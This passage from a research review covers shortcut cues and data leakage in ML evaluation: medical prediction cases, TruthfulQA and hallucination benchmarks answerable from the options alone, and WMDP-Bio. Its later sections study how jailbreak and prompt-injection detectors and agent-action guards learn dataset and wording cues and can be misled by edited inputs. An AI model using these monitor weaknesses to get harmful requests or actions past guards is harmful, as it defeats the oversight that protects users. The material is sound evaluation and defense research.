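A stronger test would use documents from before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance dropped when the researchers did this. They point out that such a drop can come partly from missing information that was legitimately relevant, so it isn't a pure measure of leakage either.

### A new hospital, and a rule about asthma

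A list of features would have been useless for chest X-rays, because the features are pixels. Zech and colleagues found the problem by testing their pneumonia network at a third hospital system. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a problem before they trained anything, because they knew where their COVID images came from, and a test on Spanish X-rays confirmed the problem.

In another famous pneumonia case, researchers did first find the flaw through a readable model, although the flaw was not a leak. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

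The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment worked. Asthma is also a legitimate feature, since a doctor knows about it at admission. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody could see.

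Testing the model at another hospital would not have exposed this problem if doctors there also gave asthma patients extra care. The model's predictions would have stayed accurate until somebody acted on them. This is probably the best argument for examining how a model makes its predictions even when it scores just as well on new data.

### Cases sorted by what came first

The table below lists famous cases, not a random sample, so it probably exaggerates how often reading the features exposes a flaw. People are more likely to remember, and newspapers to report, a striking feature such as a shrimp virus or a rule about asthma than a missing test set.

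Most of the systematic reviewers behind the list of 648 papers worked from the text alone, so reading descriptions of methods has exposed leakage in far more papers than examining features has. Rosset and colleagues recommend looking for leaks by exploring the data, questioning results that are better than expected, and trying the model early in its real setting. They base this advice on experience, and they doubt that they found every leak even in the two competitions they won.

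| What first exposed the flaw | Case | Flaw | Measured inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a feature ranking | Hypertension | Blood-pressure drugs as features | Unknown |
| Reading a feature ranking, then the raw data | Cancer microbes | Human DNA counted as microbial, and normalised values that marked the cancer type | Unknown |
| Reading a model's rules | Asthma and pneumonia | Effect of treatment mistaken for low risk (not a leak) | None |
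| Extracting a tree | VPN detector | Misaligned file headers | Unknown |
| Exploring the raw data | KDD Cup breast cancer | Patient number revealed the batch | Cancer patients found: 83% to 88%; healthy patients cleared: about 200 to 1,100 |
| Exploring the raw data | Hospital-acquired pneumonia | Traces of deleted diagnosis codes | AUC 0.80 to 0.88 when a model could use them |
| Knowing when staff record the data | Deaths in hospital | Diagnosis codes finalised after discharge | Unknown |
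| Knowing how judges write, then reading the inputs | Employment Tribunal | Summaries that hint at the outcome | Macro-F1 0.616 to 0.623 from the listed phrases |
| Testing at a new site | Pneumonia X-rays | Network recognised the hospital | AUC 0.931, against 0.815 at the new site |
| Knowing the image sources, then testing at a new site | COVID X-rays | Network used cues to the image's source | Half of predictive performance lost at the new site |
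| Reading and rerunning code | Civil war | Outcomes leaked through filled-in values and other features | AUC up to 0.30 too high |

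## Do truthfulness and hallucination benchmarks give their answers away?

Since January 2025, three groups of researchers have shown that a program can do well on multiple-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators replaced the format after the first demonstration, but the other two groups showed the same for the new format.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about things many people get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. It was designed for models to answer in their own words. To help with grading, each question comes with several true and false reference answers, many of them paraphrases of each other. TruthfulQA also includes a multiple-choice test made from these, with one true answer and four or five false ones per question. The original scoring calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most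 probable one as its choice. Later users often put all the options in one prompt, which lets a model compare them.

### Two rules for taking the test

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 of the multiple-choice questions and found two rules for finding the right answer without seeing the question. The first is to eliminate any answer that implies another one, because only one answer can be right. If "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, then "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would be correct too, so the first can't be the answer. The second is to pick the odd one out. For example, if five options describe something happening to you and one states that nothing happens, the odd one out is the option where nothing happens.

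Random guessing gets 22.4% of these questions right. Always picking the odd one out gets 73%, and combining the rules gets 79.6% in theory. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in the first rule as Turner originally applied it, so 79.6% may be slightly too high.

The working version, a small decision tree, scored 66.6%. It applied both rules, took whichever left fewer options and guessed among those. Anyone can read the tree, but its inputs came from a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which labeled which answers implied others and which was the odd one out. Gemini wasn't given the questions, but its factual knowledge might have led it to label a true answer as the odd one out. So the rules may not account for all of the 66.6%.

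*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) distinguishes two ways the options alone can reveal the answer. A model can compare the options, as both of these rules do, or it can judge each option on its own, for instance by treating options that contain "not" as usually wrong.

### The two-option version

In response, TruthfulQA added a version with only two options for each question, one true and one false, so that neither is the odd one out. Each false answer was chosen to express the misconception and, where possible, to resemble the true answer in length and format.

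They also compared models' scores on the two versions. The scores were closely correlated, and nearly all models did better with two options. If the extra options had given capable models useful hints, those models should have done better on the old version. From this, they concluded that models had probably not exploited the tricks much and that past results were likely valid.

That is reasonable evidence against heavy use of the rules, but it can't rule out occasional use, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. If it used both rules perfectly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score about 92% on the old version. The old version is easier only if more than half of the model's guesses on it are right, so a model that used the rules occasionally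 would still do better on the new version.

### A classifier that saw only the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested the new two-option version of TruthfulQA with a partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives only the answer options. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option. For benchmarks without a training set, they trained on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half. The classifier was right on 83% of the TruthfulQA questions, where guessing gives 50%. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, did about as well.

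Chandak and colleagues also found that a trained classifier can exploit shortcuts in a benchmark even after a repair that works against prompted models. Other researchers had found that a model prompted with only the options could get up to 70% of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, right. They released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompted models did worse without the question. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original.

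The 83% on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because many of the answer options are complete claims. One answer to the watermelon question is that the seeds pass through your digestive system, and another is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. Anybody who knows some biology can choose between them without seeing the question, and TruthfulQA is supposed to measure that knowledge.

Whether models can answer from the options alone depends heavily on the form of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) compares a bank of law questions whose options are legal propositions with LEXam, whose 1,655 four-option law questions list numbered statements and offer options like "i und iii". Models could often answer questions from the bank without seeing the question text, but not those from LEXam, because "i und iii" is meaningless without the numbered statements.

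### Six features of the wording

Namjoo and colleagues avoided the problem of knowledge by using features that contain almost none. For each answer, they recorded:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negations it contains
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

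Their regression reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715 in grouped cross-validation on all 1,580 answers, with both answers to each question kept in the same fold.

Negation is the main cue. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false answers. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and 0. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. Length matters much less, because true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, apparently as a result of deliberate matching.

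Namjoo and colleagues point out that 68.9% was higher than the top score of 66.9% on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. The comparison is not very impressive, because the leading model had only 8 billion parameters. The two figures also measure different things, since the leaderboard scores models that have read the questions.

The options-only classifier was right 14 percentage points more often than the regression. The difference could come from other cues in the wording, knowledge of the facts, or both, and the classifier's score can't separate them. The regression is less accurate, but it shows that too many of the true answers start with "No", which a benchmark designer can act on. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) had earlier used a similar approach, showing that simple classifiers could predict the right answers on several benchmarks with good accuracy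 from single words and pairs of words in the prompts.

### Hallucination benchmarks that reward short answers

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on 13 other datasets. Two benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, were much worse than TruthfulQA:

| Dataset | What it tests | AUC from six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Telling correct answers from hallucinated ones | 0.973 |
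| MedHallu | The same, for medical research questions | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.578 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, correct answers average 2.3 words and hallucinated ones 11.2. Removing length and the other two word-choice features lowers the AUC to 0.544. Turner and Kurzeja had already found that a single rule, calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination, is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the same task.

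A detector could score very well on HaluEval QA by flagging long answers as hallucinations, but this shortcut would also make it flag nearly everything from a chatbot that writes in full sentences. Another benchmark, HaluBench, inherits the flaw because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval QA. The six features reach an AUC of 0.971 on those examples.

MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical abstract with a false answer written by a language model. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features, so length is only part of the problem. Medical researchers and language models write differently, and any benchmark that takes its true and false answers from different kinds of author is likely to have the same problem.

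### How Audit-Prune removes pairs

Because the regression is readable, Namjoo and colleagues could use it to decide which questions to remove. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, gives each pair of answers $i$ a score:

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value for feature $f$ minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the same gap between the average true answer and the average false answer, and $\beta_f$ is the feature's weight in the regression. The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap, and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore gets a high score if its answers differ in the way that true and false answers usually differ, on features with large weights in the regression.

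For example, suppose the true answer is "No, water cannot be turned into wine" and the false one is "Yes, miracles allow water to be turned into wine". The standard deviations and weights in this table are invented, and for simplicity it leaves out the average length of words:

| Feature | True | False | Gap | Standard deviation | Standardised gap | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
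| Number of negations | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0.5 | +4.0 | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| Opens with a negation | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.4 | +2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Number of words | 7 | 9 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Word count adds nothing because true answers are usually a little longer, and here the true answer is shorter. Neither answer hedges or repeats a word, so those features add nothing either, and the total is 3.45. With the same invented numbers, the two watermelon answers score only 0.10, because neither contains a negation and the true answer is just two words longer.

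The procedure then works as follows:

1. Remove the pair with the highest score.
2. Refit the regression on the remaining pairs, and recalculate the standard deviations, the average gaps and the cross-validated AUC.
3. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that don't push the AUC over the limit. Keep going until no more will fit.

The refitting matters because each removal changes what still separates the true answers from the false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

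With an AUC limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune cut the 790 pairs to 387, then restored 89, leaving 476. The final AUC was 0.528 and the accuracy was 52.2%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.048). The AUC is probably a little too low, since the procedure chose pairs to reduce it.

Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the 476 pairs could also contain cues that the six features don't capture, despite the low AUC. GoldenSwag seemed free of cues too until somebody trained a classifier on it. A natural check would be to train an options-only model on half of the pairs and test it on the other half, although some of its success could again come from knowing the answers.

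### When "no" is the right answer

A more basic objection is that negation may belong in the true answers. The questions are about misconceptions, and the natural reply to a misconception is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues agree that a negative answer is often appropriate, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much about the right answer through wording.

The objection has some force, because the pruning didn't affect all subjects equally:

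| Category | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Politics | 1 of 10 |
| Nutrition | 3 of 16 |
| Superstitions | 6 of 22 |
| Myths and fairytales | 6 of 21 |
| Misconceptions | 78 of 100 |
| Confusion between people | 19 of 23 |
| Misinformation | 6 of 6 |

The pruning removed almost three quarters of the pairs about superstitions, where "nothing happens" tends to be the true answer. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, and all 37 categories keep at least one pair, but the smaller benchmark has less of what TruthfulQA was designed to test as well as less of the leak. Rewriting the answers could avoid this, for example by adding negations to more of the false ones, but somebody would have to check that each new answer was still false.

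Whether or not negation belongs in TruthfulQA, a model that learns "negative means true" will make mistakes elsewhere. Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 new answer pairs in which the false answer contains the negations and hedges and the true answer is a short, plain statement. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The researchers trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, each using the internal representations of a different language model, then trained them again on the 476 pairs.

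Training on the cleaned data significantly improved accuracy on the new pairs for five of the nine classifiers. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, and the one based on ModernBERT from 61.8% to 73.3%. Training on random sets of 476 pairs didn't help either of them, so the smaller size of the cleaned set can't explain the improvement. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to wording, training on the cleaned data made no significant difference for any of the nine.

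The Llama classifier's 26.7% accuracy is far below chance, so the classifier must have relied on wording that pointed to the wrong answer. This is good evidence that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn the cue, which is a concern for anyone who uses the benchmark's answers to train a truth detector. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which were not deliberately trained on these answers and can read the question. The new false answers are also rather convoluted, which may have made them harder to classify for other reasons.

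### Do language models use the cues when they can read the question?

A leak in a benchmark doesn't show that a particular model used it. The most direct test uses questions that can't be answered from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six common-sense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but have different right answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that looks only at the options must give the same answer to both questions, so it can't do better than chance.

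Balepur and Rudinger collected 820 such questions and tested 12 language models. Most of the models could beat guessing on the original benchmarks when shown only the answer options. But their ranking on the new set was nearly the same as on the originals, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to the options. The models are old, and the test would miss a cue that all of them used to the same degree. The test would also be hard to repeat on TruthfulQA, because most of that benchmark's options are true or false whatever the question is.

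Namjoo and colleagues also compared how 14 models ranked on the cleaned set of 476 pairs and on the full benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.915, against an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. About 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so the pruning seems to have changed the order little more than removing pairs at random would.

This suggests that relative scores on TruthfulQA may survive the leak, but I wouldn't lean on it heavily.

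The 476 pairs are part of the full benchmark, so some correlation is inevitable. The models also range from the tiny DistilGPT2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, so their order is unlikely to change. Even a preserved ranking doesn't show that the absolute scores are right. If negation added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same even though every score would be ten points too high.

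Stronger models seem to rely less on superficial cues, even when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote while answering science questions from the options alone. The models sometimes picked an option for a silly reason, such as that it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and 9% of the cases where they answered incorrectly. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

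Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, applied this idea to TruthfulQA and 11 other benchmarks. They gave three leading models only the answer options and asked each to choose an answer and guess the question. By majority vote, the models got 83% of TruthfulQA right, which is by coincidence the same figure as the trained classifier's. Balepur and colleagues then counted a shortcut only where the models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question, which left 6%.

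The true share is probably somewhere in between. It's easy to guess the question from an answer about growing watermelons in your stomach, but a model that has guessed it could still choose an answer because it starts with "No". The models may also have remembered some questions, since the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA online. But other evidence suggests that the shortcuts didn't inflate scores much. Ten models that were given the questions averaged 60% on the TruthfulQA items with shortcuts and 78% on the rest. Dropping the items with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks didn't change the ten models' ranking.

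*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, however, reports evidence that some families of language models may rely on simple word cues to solve benchmarks.

### Shortcuts in a test of dangerous knowledge

The same problem affects WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, so a lower score is better. Shortcuts raise the score, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is and can make a safeguard look less effective.

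O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after filtering such biology out of the training data. Before testing them, they checked the benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, where guessing gives 25%. Three other language models that received only the options scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three random guessers would agree on the right answer to about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 aside as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test:

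| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply about 39.3% overall, so one of its three figures seems to be slightly off.)

The main finding also holds on the robust questions, where the strong filter removes about 47% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, compared with about 46% on the full benchmark. The strong filter looks better than the weak one on the full benchmark but worse on the robust questions, though a gap of less than one percentage point on 868 questions could easily be chance.

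The middle column also suggests that "shortcut" is too simple a name for those 405 questions. Strongly filtering biology out of the training data lowered the score from 73% to 49%, and it should have made little difference if the wording alone gave away the answers. Many of the questions must therefore have depended partly on biology. The three models used to identify them have extensive knowledge of biology and could have recognised a true statement among the options. As with TruthfulQA, when a capable model answers without seeing the question, its score reflects a mix of cues and knowledge. A readable audit of WMDP-Bio might separate the two, and the longest-answer rule is already a start.

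O'Brien and colleagues also tried a format that presents each answer to the model separately. The test calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for length, and picks the answer with the highest result. This is close to TruthfulQA's original scoring. It prevents the model from comparing options, though the model could still favour a certain style of answer. On the 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing.

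The format may be a poor measure of knowledge, so the filtered models' score of about 34% on the robust questions doesn't prove that they knew nothing and relied on leftover shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues tested the format on mathematics problems, where software could check whether a model's own written answer was correct. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with that check and 1 is perfect agreement, this format scored 0.07 and ordinary multiple choice only 0.26.

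They prefer to drop the options entirely. In answer matching, the model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. Agreement on the mathematics problems was at least 0.97, even with a small model as the checker. Answer matching also changed the ranking of several models on two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. This is another reason not to assume that rankings will stay the same, although writing an answer is a different task from choosing one.

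Answer matching has its own drawbacks. More than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues examined were too vague without the options or had several right answers, and they didn't test whether a model could fool the checker with a vague response. For TruthfulQA, answer matching would mean returning to something like its original free-form test.

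## Do detectors of attacks and harmful requests learn the dataset instead?

Developers often put a detector in front of a language model to stop it from acting on malicious prompts. They usually train the detector on malicious prompts from one set of sources and harmless prompts from another, much as MedHallu takes its true and false answers from different kinds of author. Detectors trained on such data learn the dataset to a considerable extent. Their scores drop on prompts from new sources, and on several popular datasets a simple classifier that only counts words scores nearly as well. But on more closely matched prompts, some detectors clearly use more than word counts.

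### Probes and readable features

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, that takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Probes are attractive as safety monitors because the model computes the activations anyway, so the extra check adds almost no computation. A probe is simple, but it isn't a readable surrogate. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so a person can learn little from its weight.

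A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to make the activations readable. It is trained to convert each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original list from those features. The one Fomin used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token. People name a feature by looking at what the texts that activate it most have in common, such as role-play or explosives. A logistic regression on these features is a surrogate fitted directly to the true labels, and a reader can list the features with the largest weights.

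The feature names need some caution. Fomin lists the ten features that contributed most to the classification of one jailbreak attempt (a prompt meant to talk a model out of its safety rules). The prompt is in plain English, but three of the ten features are named after foreign languages, encodings or garbled characters. One of the wholly malicious datasets consists of multilingual jailbreaks, so the classifier may have been recognising that dataset, or the names may be wrong.

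### What happens when a whole dataset is missing

Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These range from direct requests for harmful material to instructions hidden in emails. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, and a classifier can nearly always identify which dataset a prompt came from. Holding out whole datasets lowered the detector's AUC from 0.996 to 0.912. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, where the AUC was 0.997, so conventional separate test sets did not reveal the problem either. With the other three language models Fomin tried, holding out datasets lowered the AUC by between 0.080 and 0.165.

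The loss varied a lot from one dataset to another:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (prompt injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

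Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, so datasets with only one label can't explain the whole drop. Knowing which of these five datasets a prompt came from doesn't reveal its label. The detector must therefore also have learned how each dataset's malicious prompts differ from its benign ones, and those differences didn't carry over to other datasets.

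Detection may drop on a held-out dataset because it contains a kind of attack that the others lack, which wouldn't indicate a shortcut. But the results also varied widely between datasets of the same kind. The detector caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests.

The overall AUC of 0.912 may exaggerate the loss a little, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. Within single held-out datasets, which avoid this problem, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking really was poor for some of them.

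### Finding the shortcuts among the features

To find out which readable features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin retrained the logistic regression without each dataset in turn and watched the weights. The retention of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's weight when the classifier is trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The minimum picks out the dataset whose absence hurts the feature most. Take two features and three datasets, with invented numbers:

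| Missing dataset | Weight of feature A | Share kept | Weight of feature B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | | 1.5 | |
| Emails | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| General questions | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.07 |

Feature A has a retention of 0.10 and Feature B has 0.80. Nearly all of A's weight comes from the role-play jailbreaks, although A looks like the stronger sign of an attack when all the data are present. A negative retention would mean that the weight changed sign, so a feature that had counted towards "malicious" now counted towards "benign", or the reverse.

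Fomin treats a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Reading the list of features would not have been enough to spot all of these shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, as a good sign of an attack should be. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. A patient number is suspicious on sight, but it took the hold-out test to identify these features as shortcuts. The readable model was useful afterwards for showing which features had failed.

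Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, either. InjecAgent is the only one of the 18 datasets whose attacks are hidden in the output of an agent's tools, so a feature that correctly recognised such attacks could lose most of its weight without that dataset. However, a feature that picks up a formatting quirk shared by several datasets could keep its weight whichever one is left out.

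### Why the usual remedies didn't help

Deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUC on held-out datasets with both kinds of prompt from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much the same information. Jacobs and colleagues had the same problem with the VPN detector's three bytes. Because of this overlap, Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin tried seven remedies in all:

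| Remedy | Change in held-out performance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Penalising activations that reveal the dataset during training | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Giving smaller datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
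| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last of these is the most informative. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, and removing one deletes whatever information lies along it. Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset improved detection by 21 points on one dataset and worsened it by 34 points on another, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points). So information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack, and removing one will damage the other. The search for good settings wasn't exhaustive, and some other remedy may work better.

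### Three levels of evidence about a guard

Fomin's hold-out test shows that a detector generalises poorly. It doesn't show which cue was responsible for any one decision. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three claims that are easy to run together. Their subject is guards for AI agents. An agent acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, and a guard is a model that approves or blocks each call before it happens. The three claims are:

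1. A simple cue predicts the labels in the test data.
2. The guard's decisions track the cue.
3. Changing only the cue changes the guard's decision.

The first is a fact about the dataset that a readable surrogate or a partial-input baseline can establish. The second is a correlation, which may arise because the cue accompanies real danger. Only the third comes from an experiment on the guard.

For the first level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a very simple surrogate, a lookup table. It labels each call according to whether that tool's calls were mostly safe or mostly unsafe in the training data, and uses no other information. They tested it on 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in four domains, including banking. The lookup table had an F1 of 0.901 in cross-validation that kept all steps from an interaction in the same fold. Of the 51 tools, 40 had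 the same label on every call. When a whole domain was held out, F1 fell to 0.495.

That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because only 17% of the steps in a held-out domain used a tool that also appeared in the other domains, and the lookup table labelled every unknown tool safe. On steps with a familiar tool, it did no better than chance when safe and unsafe steps were weighted equally. This is good evidence that the high cross-validation score came from memorised tool names, but it doesn't show that a guard that can read the user's request and the tool's description would fail in the same way.

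Weighting every step equally, rather than every interaction, can inflate a guard's score, as happened on a second dataset, drawn from the AgentHarm benchmark. It has 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps each and the 125 benign ones average 1.6, so most of the steps are unsafe. TS-Guard, a published guard, had an F1 of 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction counted equally.

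TS-Guard behaved almost identically under both weightings. Going by the published accuracies, it caught about 97% of the unsafe cases either way, and wrongly blocked 46% of the safe ones when counting steps and 42% when weighting interactions equally. The main difference was the share of unsafe cases, which fell from 72% to 37%. Because so many steps are unsafe, even a guard that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.836 when counting steps. That guard would get about 0.54 under equal weighting, so TS-Guard's lead over it grows. The fall in F1 is a reason to distrust the 0.902 as a headline figure, but it isn't evidence that TS-Guard relies on a shortcut.

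For the second level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared safe AgentDojo steps with and without a cue that appears in every unsafe step. One of seven guards, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the cue and 0.4% of those without it. For the other six guards, the difference was about 4 to 10 percentage points. The steps with the cue also differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison could only suggest which guard to test.

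They then tested that guard on 64 steps, half of them safe, by changing the cues and leaving the rest of each record alone. Because the guard's answers can vary between runs, they queried it three times on every version and included a version with only a trivial layout change. The guard's blocking rate fell by 8 points or rose by 11, depending on the edit, while the layout change shifted it by less than 2 points. The guard still blocked every unsafe action, so the edits affected only its false alarms. Its measured accuracy was 73% on the original records, 82% after one edit and 62% after another.

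Two other guards barely changed. One of them, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, had shown a 10-point difference at the second level, so correlation with the cue was a poor guide to whether changing the cue mattered. The Haiku result has limited generality because the 64 steps weren't a random sample. Also, nobody independently checked that the edits preserved each step's meaning. If an edit makes an action look more or less risky to a sensible reader, a guard that responds to it isn't making a mistake.

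### When counting words does as well as a probe

A word-count baseline is the usual test of whether a probe needs the activations. It fits a simple classifier to counts of the words or short phrases in each prompt, so its predictions must come from the vocabulary. It is also easy to interpret, because each word or phrase has its own weight.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that used only word counts, treating each word as separate evidence, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The probes did badly on other datasets. One for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on familiar data but caught 29% of the prompts in HarmBench.

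A close match between the two scores doesn't prove that the probe uses the same words, because both could do well if the test is easy. Wang and colleagues got better evidence by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. So the probes' classifications depended heavily on how a request was phrased.

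The language models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models could evidently tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the training data had let the probes succeed without learning that distinction.

Other tasks have similar problems. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reach AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues examined detectors that check whether a text breaks a written rule, such as a deadline for deleting personal data. A word-count model could solve four of seven public benchmarks without access to the rule. When they deleted the rule from the input or swapped it for another, the accuracy of every guard and probe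 they tested stayed the same. Some of the guards never receive the rule, so their accuracy couldn't have changed. But one guard that does receive it cited the position of the relevant clause correctly more than 90% of the time, and its verdicts still hardly changed when the clause was replaced with a permissive one.

On prompts from datasets absent from training, Sadhu and colleagues' own probe and word counts both averaged an AUC of 0.728. But the probe did far better on a set of regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) and far worse on legal questions (0.549 against 0.865), so the two were detecting different things.

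### Harder tests, where probes keep a lead

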